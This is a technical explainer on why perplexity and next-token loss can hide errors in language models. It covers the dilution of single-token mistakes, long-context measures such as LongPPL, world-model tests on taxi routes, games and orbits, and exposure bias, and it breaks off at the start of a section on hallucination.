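Suppose a model gives every token of a 1,000-token text a probability of 0.99, so its perplexity is 1.010. If it instead gives one important token, such as the number in a drug dose, a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 1.017. Perplexity is a geometric mean, so making one token 990 times less probable multiplies it by 990^(1/1000), or about 1.007. A model that gave all 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.983 would have the same perplexity without making any mistake. On text of ordinary difficulty, the same error would raise the perplexity from 12.38 to 12.47.

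Tests that compare a correct sentence with a wrong one that differs by a single token avoid this dilution, because the tokens before the difference have the same probabilities in both sentences and cancel out.

### Why some strings must go wrong

Veličković and colleagues also proved that many models are bound to make such hidden mistakes. Their proof uses a copying task with three symbols: 0, 1 and a stop symbol. Given 01010 and the stop symbol, the model has to write 01010.

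The proof relies on a theorem by Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, in which each position can use only the tokens up to that point. It also requires compact position embeddings, meaning the numbers that encode the tokens' positions stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets. Rotary embeddings, which are now very common, meet this requirement.

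For such a model, by the theorem, every ε > 0 has a δ > 0 with the following property. If two prompts have the same length and last token, and differ in at most a share δ of their tokens, then the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the prompts. Changing one token before the last therefore hardly affects the prediction if the prompt is long enough.

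This happens because each layer of a Transformer takes weighted averages over the tokens. If the inputs are bounded, the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers before the network scales them to add up to 1. If the largest possible weight is 100 times the smallest, one token among 100,000 gets at most 0.1% of the total. A changed token near the start affects the few positions right after it more, but the proof shows that these positions are too small a share of the whole to matter.

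Suppose the model correctly copies a long string α at every length, always giving the right bit a probability above 1/2 + ε. Using the δ that goes with this ε, we take more than 1/δ bits of α and flip one to get a new string, β. The two prompts differ in less than a fraction δ of their tokens, and both end in the stop symbol. Given β, the model therefore still assigns the first bit of α a probability above 1/2, and greedy decoding outputs that bit. The same argument applies to every later bit, so the model outputs α when it should output β.

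The mistake hardly affects the average surprisal, which the paper calls log-perplexity. The surprisal at the flipped bit may be high, but it has an upper limit because the proof assumes that the software keeps all probabilities above some tiny minimum. Its contribution to the average therefore shrinks as the string gets longer. At the other bits, the probabilities are almost the same as for α. For example, suppose the model gives each bit of a 10,000-bit α a probability of 0.99 and, when copying β, gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.01. The log-perplexity is 0.01005 nats for α and 0.01051 for β. If the model copies α with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

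The paper measures these surprisals by conditioning on the model's own output. Teacher forcing would give much the same result. The theorem would then not cover the step right after the flipped bit, where the two histories end in different tokens, but the average dilutes that step too.

Dilution also affects training. The gradient comes from the gap between predicted and observed tokens, averaged over the string. Only one bit in β has a large gap, so the signal to correct the mistake gets weaker as the string gets longer.

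Greedy decoding makes the argument simple, but people usually sample from models. If each bit of α has an error probability of at most γ, the chance of any error in N bits is at most Nγ. For 100 bits and a γ of 0.0001, that bound is 1%. The model will almost certainly write α in response to β only if both Nγ and Nε are small. If Nγ is small but Nε is not, the theory makes no prediction. If Nγ is large, the model may be unable to copy even α reliably.

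### How far the theorem reaches in practice

The theorem does not specify how long a string has to be, so this has to be tested on real models. Pasten and colleagues asked several models to complete a sequence of 190 zeros. When they replaced one zero at random, no model changed its next token in any of 100 trials. This is not necessarily a mistake, because another zero is still a reasonable prediction.

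Their test on computer code is more worrying. They took 100 Python functions, replaced a single token in each to create a syntax error, and asked models whether each version would compile. Llama 3 8B gave different answers for the correct and broken versions in 21% of cases, and phi-4 in none. This may partly be because the models are bad at checking code in general, but the low sensitivity to a single token is what we would expect from the theorem.

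The earlier tests, in which models failed to copy a final one after a long run of zeros, check the theorem more directly. Veličković and colleagues tested both Gemma 3 4B and a small Transformer trained only on strings of up to 16 bits. In both models, the output probabilities with and without the final one moved closer together as the strings got longer, as the theorem predicts. Gemma's results were noisy because it loses count and can output many tokens besides 0 and 1, so it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early.

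The theorem does not apply to models that multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, which lets a single token keep its influence in a long text. Pasten and colleagues found that this scaling made a model much more sensitive to small changes. The theorem may also not apply to models that write out intermediate steps, if the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

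### Accuracy and confidence in one number

Veličković and colleagues also argue that log loss can mislead even without dilution, because it combines how often a model is right with how confident it is. They consider questions with two possible answers and a model that always has the same confidence c in the answer it picks. If a share a of its answers are right, its average loss is:

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

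A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has a lower loss (0.50 nats) than a model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.999 (0.69 nats), so choosing by loss would mean choosing the less accurate model. The second model's loss is about the same as that from assigning a probability of one half to each side of a coin toss.

Solving the formula for *a* gives the accuracy a model needs at each level of confidence to reach a given loss. These pairs of confidence and accuracy form an iso-perplexity curve. The table shows points on the curve for a loss of 0.50 nats.

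| Confidence | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80.0% |
| 0.90 | 82.0% |
| 0.95 | 84.7% |
| 0.99 | 89.3% |
| 0.999 | 92.8% |
| 0.999999 | 96.4% |

A model below the curve has a higher loss than the 80% model, even if it is more accurate. As confidence approaches 1, so does the required accuracy, because a single mistake at complete confidence has infinite loss.

Underconfident models can have the reverse problem. A model that is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident has a loss of 0.55 nats. Raising its confidence to 80% lowers the loss even if accuracy falls to 77%.

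### Parity on longer strings

To see how often this happens during training, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to compute parity, which is 1 if a string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. They chose parity because the rule is simple but Transformers have difficulty applying it to strings longer than those they trained on. The training strings had up to 16 bits. They saved the model every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and tested each checkpoint on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits.

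On the shorter strings, loss and the F1 score (a measure of how many answers are right) had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss almost always gave better answers. On the 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with lower loss tended to give worse answers. The checkpoint with the best F1 score on these strings had one of the highest losses and was one of the most confident.

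Results from one small model on a task chosen for its difficulty are little evidence of how common such reversals are. But they fit what happens when data change. A model can learn to be confident because its answers to familiar inputs are right, then keep much of that confidence on inputs it gets wrong more often.

### Is the penalty for overconfidence a flaw?

Log loss is arguably working as intended here. A model with a confidence of 0.999 should be wrong once in 1,000 answers, but the model above is wrong 100 times as often. A proper scoring rule has to penalize that overconfidence, and anyone who uses the stated probabilities to decide when to check an answer would be better off with the 80% model.

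The loss also splits into the two parts used in the reply. The overconfident model's 0.69 nats consist of 0.33 nats of entropy, which would remain if its confidence matched its 90% accuracy, and 0.37 nats of KL divergence due to miscalibration (the parts are rounded). Dividing its logits by a temperature of about 3.1 would remove the KL divergence without changing any of its answers. Its loss would then be lower than the 80% model's, in line with its higher accuracy.

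This is a reason to use log loss to judge a model's probabilities, but not to choose the model with the most correct answers. Someone who reads only the top answer gains nothing from the 80% model's calibrated confidence. Recalibrating both models first would help, but it requires examples with known answers from the same kind of data, and with those one could measure accuracy directly.

The problem is probably small on familiar text, since recalibration hardly changed the loss of the models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested. The case for separating accuracy from confidence is much stronger when the test data differ from the training data, as in the parity experiment.

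### Finding the tokens that matter in long texts

The practical effects of dilution are clearest in models that read long documents. Developers have often cited low perplexity as evidence that a model can handle a long context. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) argued against this, saying that perplexity may mostly reflect how a model uses nearby text.

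Fang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024) using LongEval, where a model must find a number on one line of a very long list. They calculated perplexity separately for the tokens of the number and for the rest of the answer, which mostly repeats the wording of the question. The table shows some of the results for one model, CLEX-7B.

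| Prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy | Perplexity on the number | Perplexity on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 84% | 1.23 | 2.17 |
| 11,000 | 58% | 1.51 | 2.17 |
| 19,000 | 46% | 1.89 | 2.15 |
| 28,000 | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

The model lost most of its ability to find the number, while its perplexity on the rest of the answer hardly changed.

Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues use a second model, the evaluator, to find tokens that depend on distant text. The evaluator predicts each token x twice, once with the full context and once with only a short stretch before it (about 4,000 tokens in the main tests). A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

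log P(x | full context) − log P(x | short context) > 2

log P(x | full context) > −2

With natural logarithms, a token counts as key if the full context makes it at least 7.4 times more probable and raises its probability above 0.135. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full context. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that key tokens made up only 1.42% of all tokens in 10,000 sequences from GovReport, a collection of long government reports. The number per sequence ranged from 6 to 7,127. If a model's loss fell by one nat on every key token and stayed the same on all other tokens, its ordinary perplexity would fall by only 1.4%.

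Fang and colleagues calculated both measures on 50 GovReport documents for nine models and compared them with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher benchmark scores, so a useful measure should have a strong negative correlation with those scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
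| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The contrast is large even for nine models, but dilution is not the only cause. The models use different tokenizers, which makes their perplexities per token hard to compare. The five based on Llama 2 or Mistral, with vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, had ordinary perplexities between 3.67 and 4.47, while the four with larger vocabularies were between 4.97 and 5.42. Tokenizers do not explain the whole contrast either, because of the five models with small vocabularies, FILM-7B had the worst ordinary perplexity and the second-best LongPPL.

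Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, provide a cleaner comparison. They trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data with the same tokenizer, varying only details of the architecture, and then extended the models' context windows. Scores on HELMET, another long-context benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Loss at the end of pre-training accounted for 29% of the variation in these scores, and loss at the end of the extension for only 6%. LongPPL correlated closely with HELMET and RULER. The models had similar losses, which tends to weaken any correlation, but the loss clearly did not reflect differences that mattered a great deal in use.

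A model's overall perplexity can improve greatly while the model remains useless at its task. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama 2 7B on an arithmetic task with 16,384 tokens of context, and scaled down the position numbers to fit the range the model had seen in training. This cut overall perplexity from more than 100 to 15.38, but perplexity on the answer tokens was about 16, which is worse than the 10 that guessing evenly among the ten digits would have given.

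Distant text also helps with many ordinary tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context lowered the surprisal of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. Small gains on that many tokens can outweigh large gains on the key ones. If 40% of tokens improve by 0.05 nats each, the average falls by 0.02 nats, whereas improving every key token by a full nat lowers it by only 0.014 nats. A fall in perplexity as the context grows therefore shows that a model uses distant text, but not that it can retrieve a particular fact from it.

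LongPPL depends on a capable evaluator, though the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 worked about as well as a 72-billion-parameter model. When Fang and colleagues let each model select its own key tokens, the nine scores were almost identical, presumably because each model chose tokens it already predicted well. Without the second condition, LongPPL hardly correlated with the benchmarks. It also offers little for short texts. For comparing ways of writing out short chains of reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity and 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL.

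### Training on the same idea

Fang and colleagues also turned the idea into a training loss, LongCE, which multiplies each token's surprisal by a weight:

weight = min( P(x | full context) / P(x | short context), 5 )

A token with a probability of 0.6 given the full context and 0.2 given the short context has a weight of 3. A token that is equally probable in both has a weight of 1. The model calculates the weights itself during training, so no separate evaluator is needed.

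After 200 steps of fine-tuning on books, Llama 2 7B scored 46% on LongEval with LongCE and 24% with cross-entropy. Its RULER score was 49.7 instead of 42.7, and its LongBench score was 28.2 instead of 26.9. LongCE took 79% more time, but it was already ahead on all three benchmarks after 100 steps, which would take less time than 200 steps of ordinary training. With another way of extending the context, LongCE's gains at 200 steps were 16 points on LongEval but less than one point on each of the other two benchmarks.

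The weights can distort the model's probabilities because they depend on which token occurred. If two tokens are equally likely and have fixed weights of 3 and 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. LongCE is therefore not a proper score, and it can teach a model to rely on distant text more than the data justify. On six benchmarks with shorter inputs, however, the two fine-tuned models had the same average score.

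### Averaging or the logarithm

Fang and colleagues considered whether perplexity fails on long texts because log-likelihood is the wrong measure or because the average includes too many irrelevant tokens. They argued for the second explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) similarly concluded that LongPPL and other recent work had made perplexity a useful indicator of long-context ability again.

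Veličković and colleagues think both explanations are right. They acknowledge that the copying theorem depends mainly on averaging, and that LongPPL might avoid the problem because it averages over far fewer tokens. Averaging can hide the same mistake even without logarithms. In the 10,000-bit example, 99.99% of the bits are correct, and only a check of the whole string reveals that the copy is wrong. But in the parity task the answer is a single bit, so there are no easy tokens to average it with, and loss still ranked the checkpoints badly on long strings.

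The LongEval results may show this too. With prompts of 15,000 tokens, the model Yi-6B found the number 60% of the time and had a perplexity of 2.28 on it. With 21,000 tokens, its perplexity was better, at 2.11, but its accuracy was 44%. The difference in accuracy could be chance, because there were probably about 50 prompts per length, given that every reported accuracy is a multiple of 2%.

In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a few tokens affect the average too much instead of too little. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 120 invented facts and tested it on new phrasings of the questions. Between the 5th and 12th passes through the data, the mean cross-entropy on the answers rose by 60%, while the share of wrong answers rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. The median surprisal stayed close to zero. Over the whole run, the share of wrong answers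 had a correlation of 0.84 with the median but only 0.27 with the mean.

Guo and colleagues treat the rise in mean surprisal as a problem of averaging, and it looks like one. The logarithm also contributes, because it gives a confident mistake such a high surprisal that a few can dominate the mean. Changing either the average or the logarithm would make the rise smaller.

In a second experiment, they trained models on simple stories to imitate another model's probabilities. One model imitated only the probabilities of the five most probable tokens at each step. It had the worst mean cross-entropy (1.71 nats), the best median (0.53) and the highest rating from a model judge, though the ratings differed little (2.06 out of 5, compared with 1.92 for imitating all the probabilities). Keeping only the top five tokens removes the tail of the distribution, much as nucleus sampling does, so it is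 unsurprising that the samples were better and the loss was worse. For models trained from scratch in the usual way, mean cross-entropy correlated with the judge's ratings at −0.98, about as strongly as the median did.

Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and other percentiles alongside the mean, and looking more closely when they diverge. The median cannot replace LongPPL, because it is even less sensitive to rare tokens than the mean. In the 1,000-token text with the wrong dose, the median surprisal is 0.01 nats whether the model gives the decisive token a probability of 0.99 or 0.001.

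## Why good next-token prediction can leave a structure wrong

A model can represent the world behind a text incorrectly even when almost all its predictions are acceptable. Driving directions and board game moves depend on a state that the text doesn't give explicitly, such as a taxi's location or the position of the pieces. Different states often allow the same next token, so a model can predict single tokens well without distinguishing those states.

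### A world of states and rules

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, a set of tokens, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and token. Forbidden tokens lead to a reject state with no way out, and a sequence is valid if it never reaches that state.

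A model recovers the automaton if, after any valid sequence, it can generate every valid continuation and no invalid ones. Because the softmax gives every token some probability, the researchers count a token as possible only if its probability is above 1%.

They prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if it always accepts exactly the valid next tokens. A continuation is valid when each of its tokens is valid where it appears, so a model that is never wrong about a single token is never wrong about a longer continuation. But a model that is almost always right about the next token may still be far from recovering the automaton.

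One example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is valid if its column has room. A model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 accepts exactly the valid moves unless a column is full. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%. The model is right in all of those states even though it doesn't track how many disks are in each column.

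Its loss can also be excellent. If the players choose at random among the open columns, each move has a true probability of 1/7 until a column fills up, so no model could predict those moves better.

### Testing longer continuations

Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which has room for three more disks on one board and five on the other. The other columns are nearly empty. Both boards allow all seven next moves, but only the second allows four consecutive moves in the first column.

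The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two different states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is valid from one but not the other. The Myhill–Nerode boundary between two states is the set of continuations that are valid from the first state and become invalid from the second only at their last token. For one pair of boards in the paper, these continuations are between 4 and 30 moves long, so a test that looks only at the next move cannot separate the two boards. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are valid on both.

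Vafa and colleagues propose two tests based on this idea:

- **Compression** takes two different sequences that lead to the same state, and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. In the experiments, a program samples 30 continuations after the first sequence. The model fails if any of them contains a token that falls below the threshold after the second.
- **Distinction** takes two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first sequence but not after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really does separate the two states.

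The guesser would pass every compression test, since it treats all sequences alike, but its distinction recall is zero.

### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, then compass directions and a token marking the end of the ride. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

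They generated three sets of routes: shortest paths (120 million tokens), noisy shortest paths (1.7 billion tokens), and random walks (4.7 billion tokens). To find the noisy shortest paths, they randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic. For each set, they trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and kept the one that did best on held-out data. The model they kept had 89 million parameters for shortest paths and 1.5 billion for each of the other two sets.

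On new pairs of origins and destinations, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the shortest-paths model found the shortest path 97% of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next move | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
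| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two columns show results from older tests. One measures how often the model's top choice is legal, which rounds to 100% for every model. The other uses a probe, a simple model trained to read the taxi's location from the network's internal activations. All three models do well on both tests, but none does well on compression. The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when the continuations were one move long, and about 50% when they were complete.

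To examine the random-walk model's mistakes, the researchers had it generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and drew the map that these routes implied. Their program followed each route on the real map. When the model took a street that does not exist, the program added one, choosing the nearby endpoint that made the largest number of the following moves legal. The resulting map had flyovers and streets that were labelled northwest but ran east. For comparison, the researchers put random errors into valid routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just isolated mistakes.

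They also tested how the model handled detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with a random legal one that still left enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
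| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest paths in the training data averaged about 38 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of being a detour, a route of that length has a 32% chance of containing at least one. The shortest-paths model failed on 31% of routes, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most of the affected routes fail. The random-walk model was much more robust, though its success rate fell to 51% when three quarters of the moves were replaced by the legal move it ranked lowest.

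The random walks also had about 39 times as many tokens as the shortest paths, so the training sets differ in more than the kind of route. But size is probably not the main reason, because the noisy shortest paths had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest paths, and a larger model trained on them did no better on compression or detours.

### Othello and seating puzzles

The same contrast appeared in the board game Othello. Two existing models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games, both did well on the older tests. But the championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. With random detours at 10% of moves, 5% of the championship model's games were valid, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's.

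The tests may account for part of the championship model's low score. Strong players rarely make bad moves, so an accurate model of their games should give many legal moves a probability below 1%, which the tests count as rejecting them. But the detours show a real weakness, since the model could not handle bad moves once they had been played.

Vafa and colleagues tested large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted a new clue after one set of statements and rejected the same clue after another set that allowed the same arrangements. The eight models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

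### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A later paper tests what a model has learned by training it on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reason that a model with the right picture of a world should use it when generalizing from a few examples. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each planet's coordinates divided into 7,000 bins that served as tokens. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

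They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas analyzed the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different law for each sample, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

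The researchers fine-tuned an Othello model to predict the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the real board. Predicting the next token depends mostly on knowing which moves are legal, and models trained on Othello, or on a simpler game of moving along a line, tended to treat different states alike if they allowed the same next moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits to the model's design. Training starts with unrelated vectors for neighbouring bins, so the network has to learn from data which positions are close together. In the published model, a linear formula could recover a bin's position from its vector with an R² of only 0.86, and representing distance this poorly makes it hard to learn a law that depends on distance.

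They therefore trained transformers on continuous coordinates, in a simplified version of the task. A model given the 100 previous positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

The second result follows from the physics. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately:

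r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

Here a is the acceleration, which gravity determines. A model that is given only the last two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force, whereas a model with a longer history can fit a curve and continue it. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, because fitting a curve is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore favor the one that represents Newton's law less precisely. These results come from probes, which show that the force can be read from the activations but not that the model would use it on a new task.

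### A wrong map, or a lost taxi?

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue that the random-walk taxi model does contain a good map of Manhattan. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over rides that passed through it and subtracted the overall average, which left a vector representing that place. Matching new activations to the nearest average identified the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

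The model also uses these vectors. In one test, the taxi was one move from its destination, and the researchers replaced the vector for its location with the vector for a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then output the move that would have been right from the new location. It never output that move without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when the researchers used the vectors of random intersections. In 89% of cases, a set of probes also correctly identified where a legal move would lead.

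On this account, the model makes illegal moves because it represents the taxi's location incorrectly. The vectors for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 of the activations' 1,600 dimensions, so they overlap. If the signal for the true location is weak, the vector for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may then make a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Confusing two intersections is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, and the model can use its record of recent positions to recover the true location.

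The signal was weakest late in long rides when the destination was still far away. Training rides started 9 moves from their destination, but the random pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. The hardest situations (at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 to go) made up 5.4% of the steps in the test with random pairs and 0.1% of the steps in rides like those in training.

Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression test measures. They inspected 146 pairs of routes and found the correct shared location in the activations every time, including for the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score can therefore mean that the rest of the ride is difficult, even when the model represents both routes as leading to the same place.

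Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by what a model outputs, and the random-walk model falls short by that definition. Even when Beckmann and colleagues continuously strengthened the signal for the correct location, its compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, still well below 1. But their edits are good evidence that a model can produce a bad route without having a bad internal map. Their results also support the original conclusion for the other training sets, since the same method reliably located the taxi at only 13% of intersections for the shortest-paths model and 17% for the noisy one.

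### Legal chess moves against a hostile opponent

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested 24 transformers trained on chess games. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every valid sequence of moves, a definition that needs no probability threshold. On test games similar to their training data, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

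To look for failures, the researchers had a program play white against each model. The program always made legal moves, but at each turn it chose the move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. Of the models trained on next-token prediction alone, the one trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games. A model trained on 16 million human games did so in just under 40%.

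The human-games model seemed more reliable mainly because its games stayed close to familiar positions. Each model's games started from openings in its own training data. When the researchers started with 60 random legal moves instead, the human-games model failed 86% of the time. Its apparent reliability therefore doesn't contradict the finding that models learn the rules better from random data.

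The models also failed under much easier conditions than play against a hostile opponent. When white played the legal move to which the model assigned the highest probability, the human-games model made an illegal reply in 29% of games. Such failures can occur even when the rate of legal moves is high, because a game contains many moves. If each move is legal 99.75% of the time and errors are independent, a player who makes 75 moves has a 17% chance of making at least one illegal move.

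### When a model continues its own text

The same calculation applies to any long output. Suppose only one answer is correct, and the model gets each token wrong with probability ε as long as everything before it is right. The chance that all L tokens are right is:

P(no error) = (1 − ε)^L

With an error rate of 1% and 200 tokens, this is 13%, so the answer has an 87% chance of containing a mistake.

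A language model's error rate can rise after its first mistake, because teacher forcing trains it to continue real text and never its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independent of the others, a 200-token answer has 0.2 wrong tokens on average. If the error rate is 0.1% until the first mistake and every token after that is wrong, the average is about 19.

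Predicted orbits can fail in this way. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer 50 positions of a planet and had it generate the next 50 from its own output. The errors started small but grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the input positions during training made the generated orbits much more accurate, because the model had learned to predict well from a slightly wrong history.

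Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, think the calculation proves less than critics of language models often claim. The chain rule guarantees that a perfect next-token predictor generates text with exactly the right probabilities. An imperfect one may still have learned a good plan and fail only in carrying it out. Another program could then check the output, go back to the mistake and try again. The formula also counts every departure from one exact text as a failure, although most questions have many acceptable answers. The taxi model often recovered after losing its place, so not every internal error leads to a wrong output.

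The training loss does limit how far a model's own text can drift, though the limit gets weaker with length. The forward KL divergence between whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, measured on real prefixes. If a model's loss is δ nats per token above the floor, the divergence over L tokens is therefore Lδ, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(Lδ/2)

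For 200 tokens and a δ of 0.0001, total variation distance is at most 0.1, so a given kind of mistake can be at most 10 percentage points more common in the model's text than in real text. With a δ of 0.01, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) points out that next-token loss measures error at a single step and leaves out the added error from running a model on its own output.

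### Reading the answer off the prefix

The compounding argument assumes the model has learned to predict the next token well when the prefix is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that teacher forcing can prevent the model from learning even this.

Their task uses a graph in which several separate arms lead away from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, followed by the central node and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. An easy way to do this is to start at the goal, follow the connections back to the centre and reverse the result.

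During training, however, the model receives the correct path so far at every step. After the first node of an arm, each later node is the previous node's neighbor farther from the start, so the model can look it up in the list without locating the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

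Only the first node of the arm requires looking ahead. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the other nodes contribute almost nothing to the loss, so they no longer help it learn to search backwards. The first node alone gives little help, because the model predicts it correctly only if every step of the backwards search is right. If each of five steps has 10 candidate operations, only one of 100,000 combinations works, and a nearly correct combination has no lower loss than a completely wrong one.

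The researchers trained a small transformer, a pre-trained GPT-2 Large and a Mamba model (a recurrent network) on 200,000 examples. All three fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same size and shape, the models found the right path about as often as they would have by choosing an arm at random. Except on some graphs with many arms, when the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

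An average over tokens would make this failure look mild. Suppose there are five arms of four nodes each, and a model guesses the first node but looks up the other three correctly. It gets 80% of the nodes right when it sees the real prefix, but only 20% of the paths right when it writes them itself.

Two changes to the training support this explanation. In the first, the models had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, so they could find each node with a simple lookup. This greatly improved accuracy, even for models trained from scratch. The second, called teacherless training, replaced the correct path in the input with placeholder tokens, which removed the shortcut. This usually made the task too hard for the models to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first,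 as it would if it were working backwards.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, a reply from later in 2024, treats the shortcut as a hypothesis and notes that the teacherless method did not work consistently. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the failure to learn the first step with exposure bias. A model that never learned that step will probably get it wrong when it generates an answer, and the rest of the answer then builds on that mistake.

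Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking and retrying cannot recover a plan that the model never learned. Retrying could still find the answer here, because it is easy to check whether a path ends at the goal. If the model picked one of five arms at random on each attempt, 10 attempts would include the right path 89% of the time. This gets much harder when the first step has thousands of options or when a wrong answer is difficult to recognize.

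The researchers suspect that stories have the same problem, though they acknowledge that this is hard to test. A writer may need to plan the backstory before writing the conflict that opens the novel, but a model in training can predict the resolution from the chapters it has already seen. The problem should be smaller when the training text includes the intermediate reasoning before the answer. In the graph task, that would mean writing out the path backwards first, so that the first node of the answer is also a simple lookup.

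## Why a model with low loss still states falsehoods

Suppose a language model has to complete a sentence that gives someone's birthday, and its training data never mention the date. If all 365 dates are equally likely, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each one a probability of 1/365. The true date then has a surprisal of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. But a date sampled from this distribution is wrong 364 times in 365. Greedy decoding is no more accurate, because the top-ranked date is also a guess.

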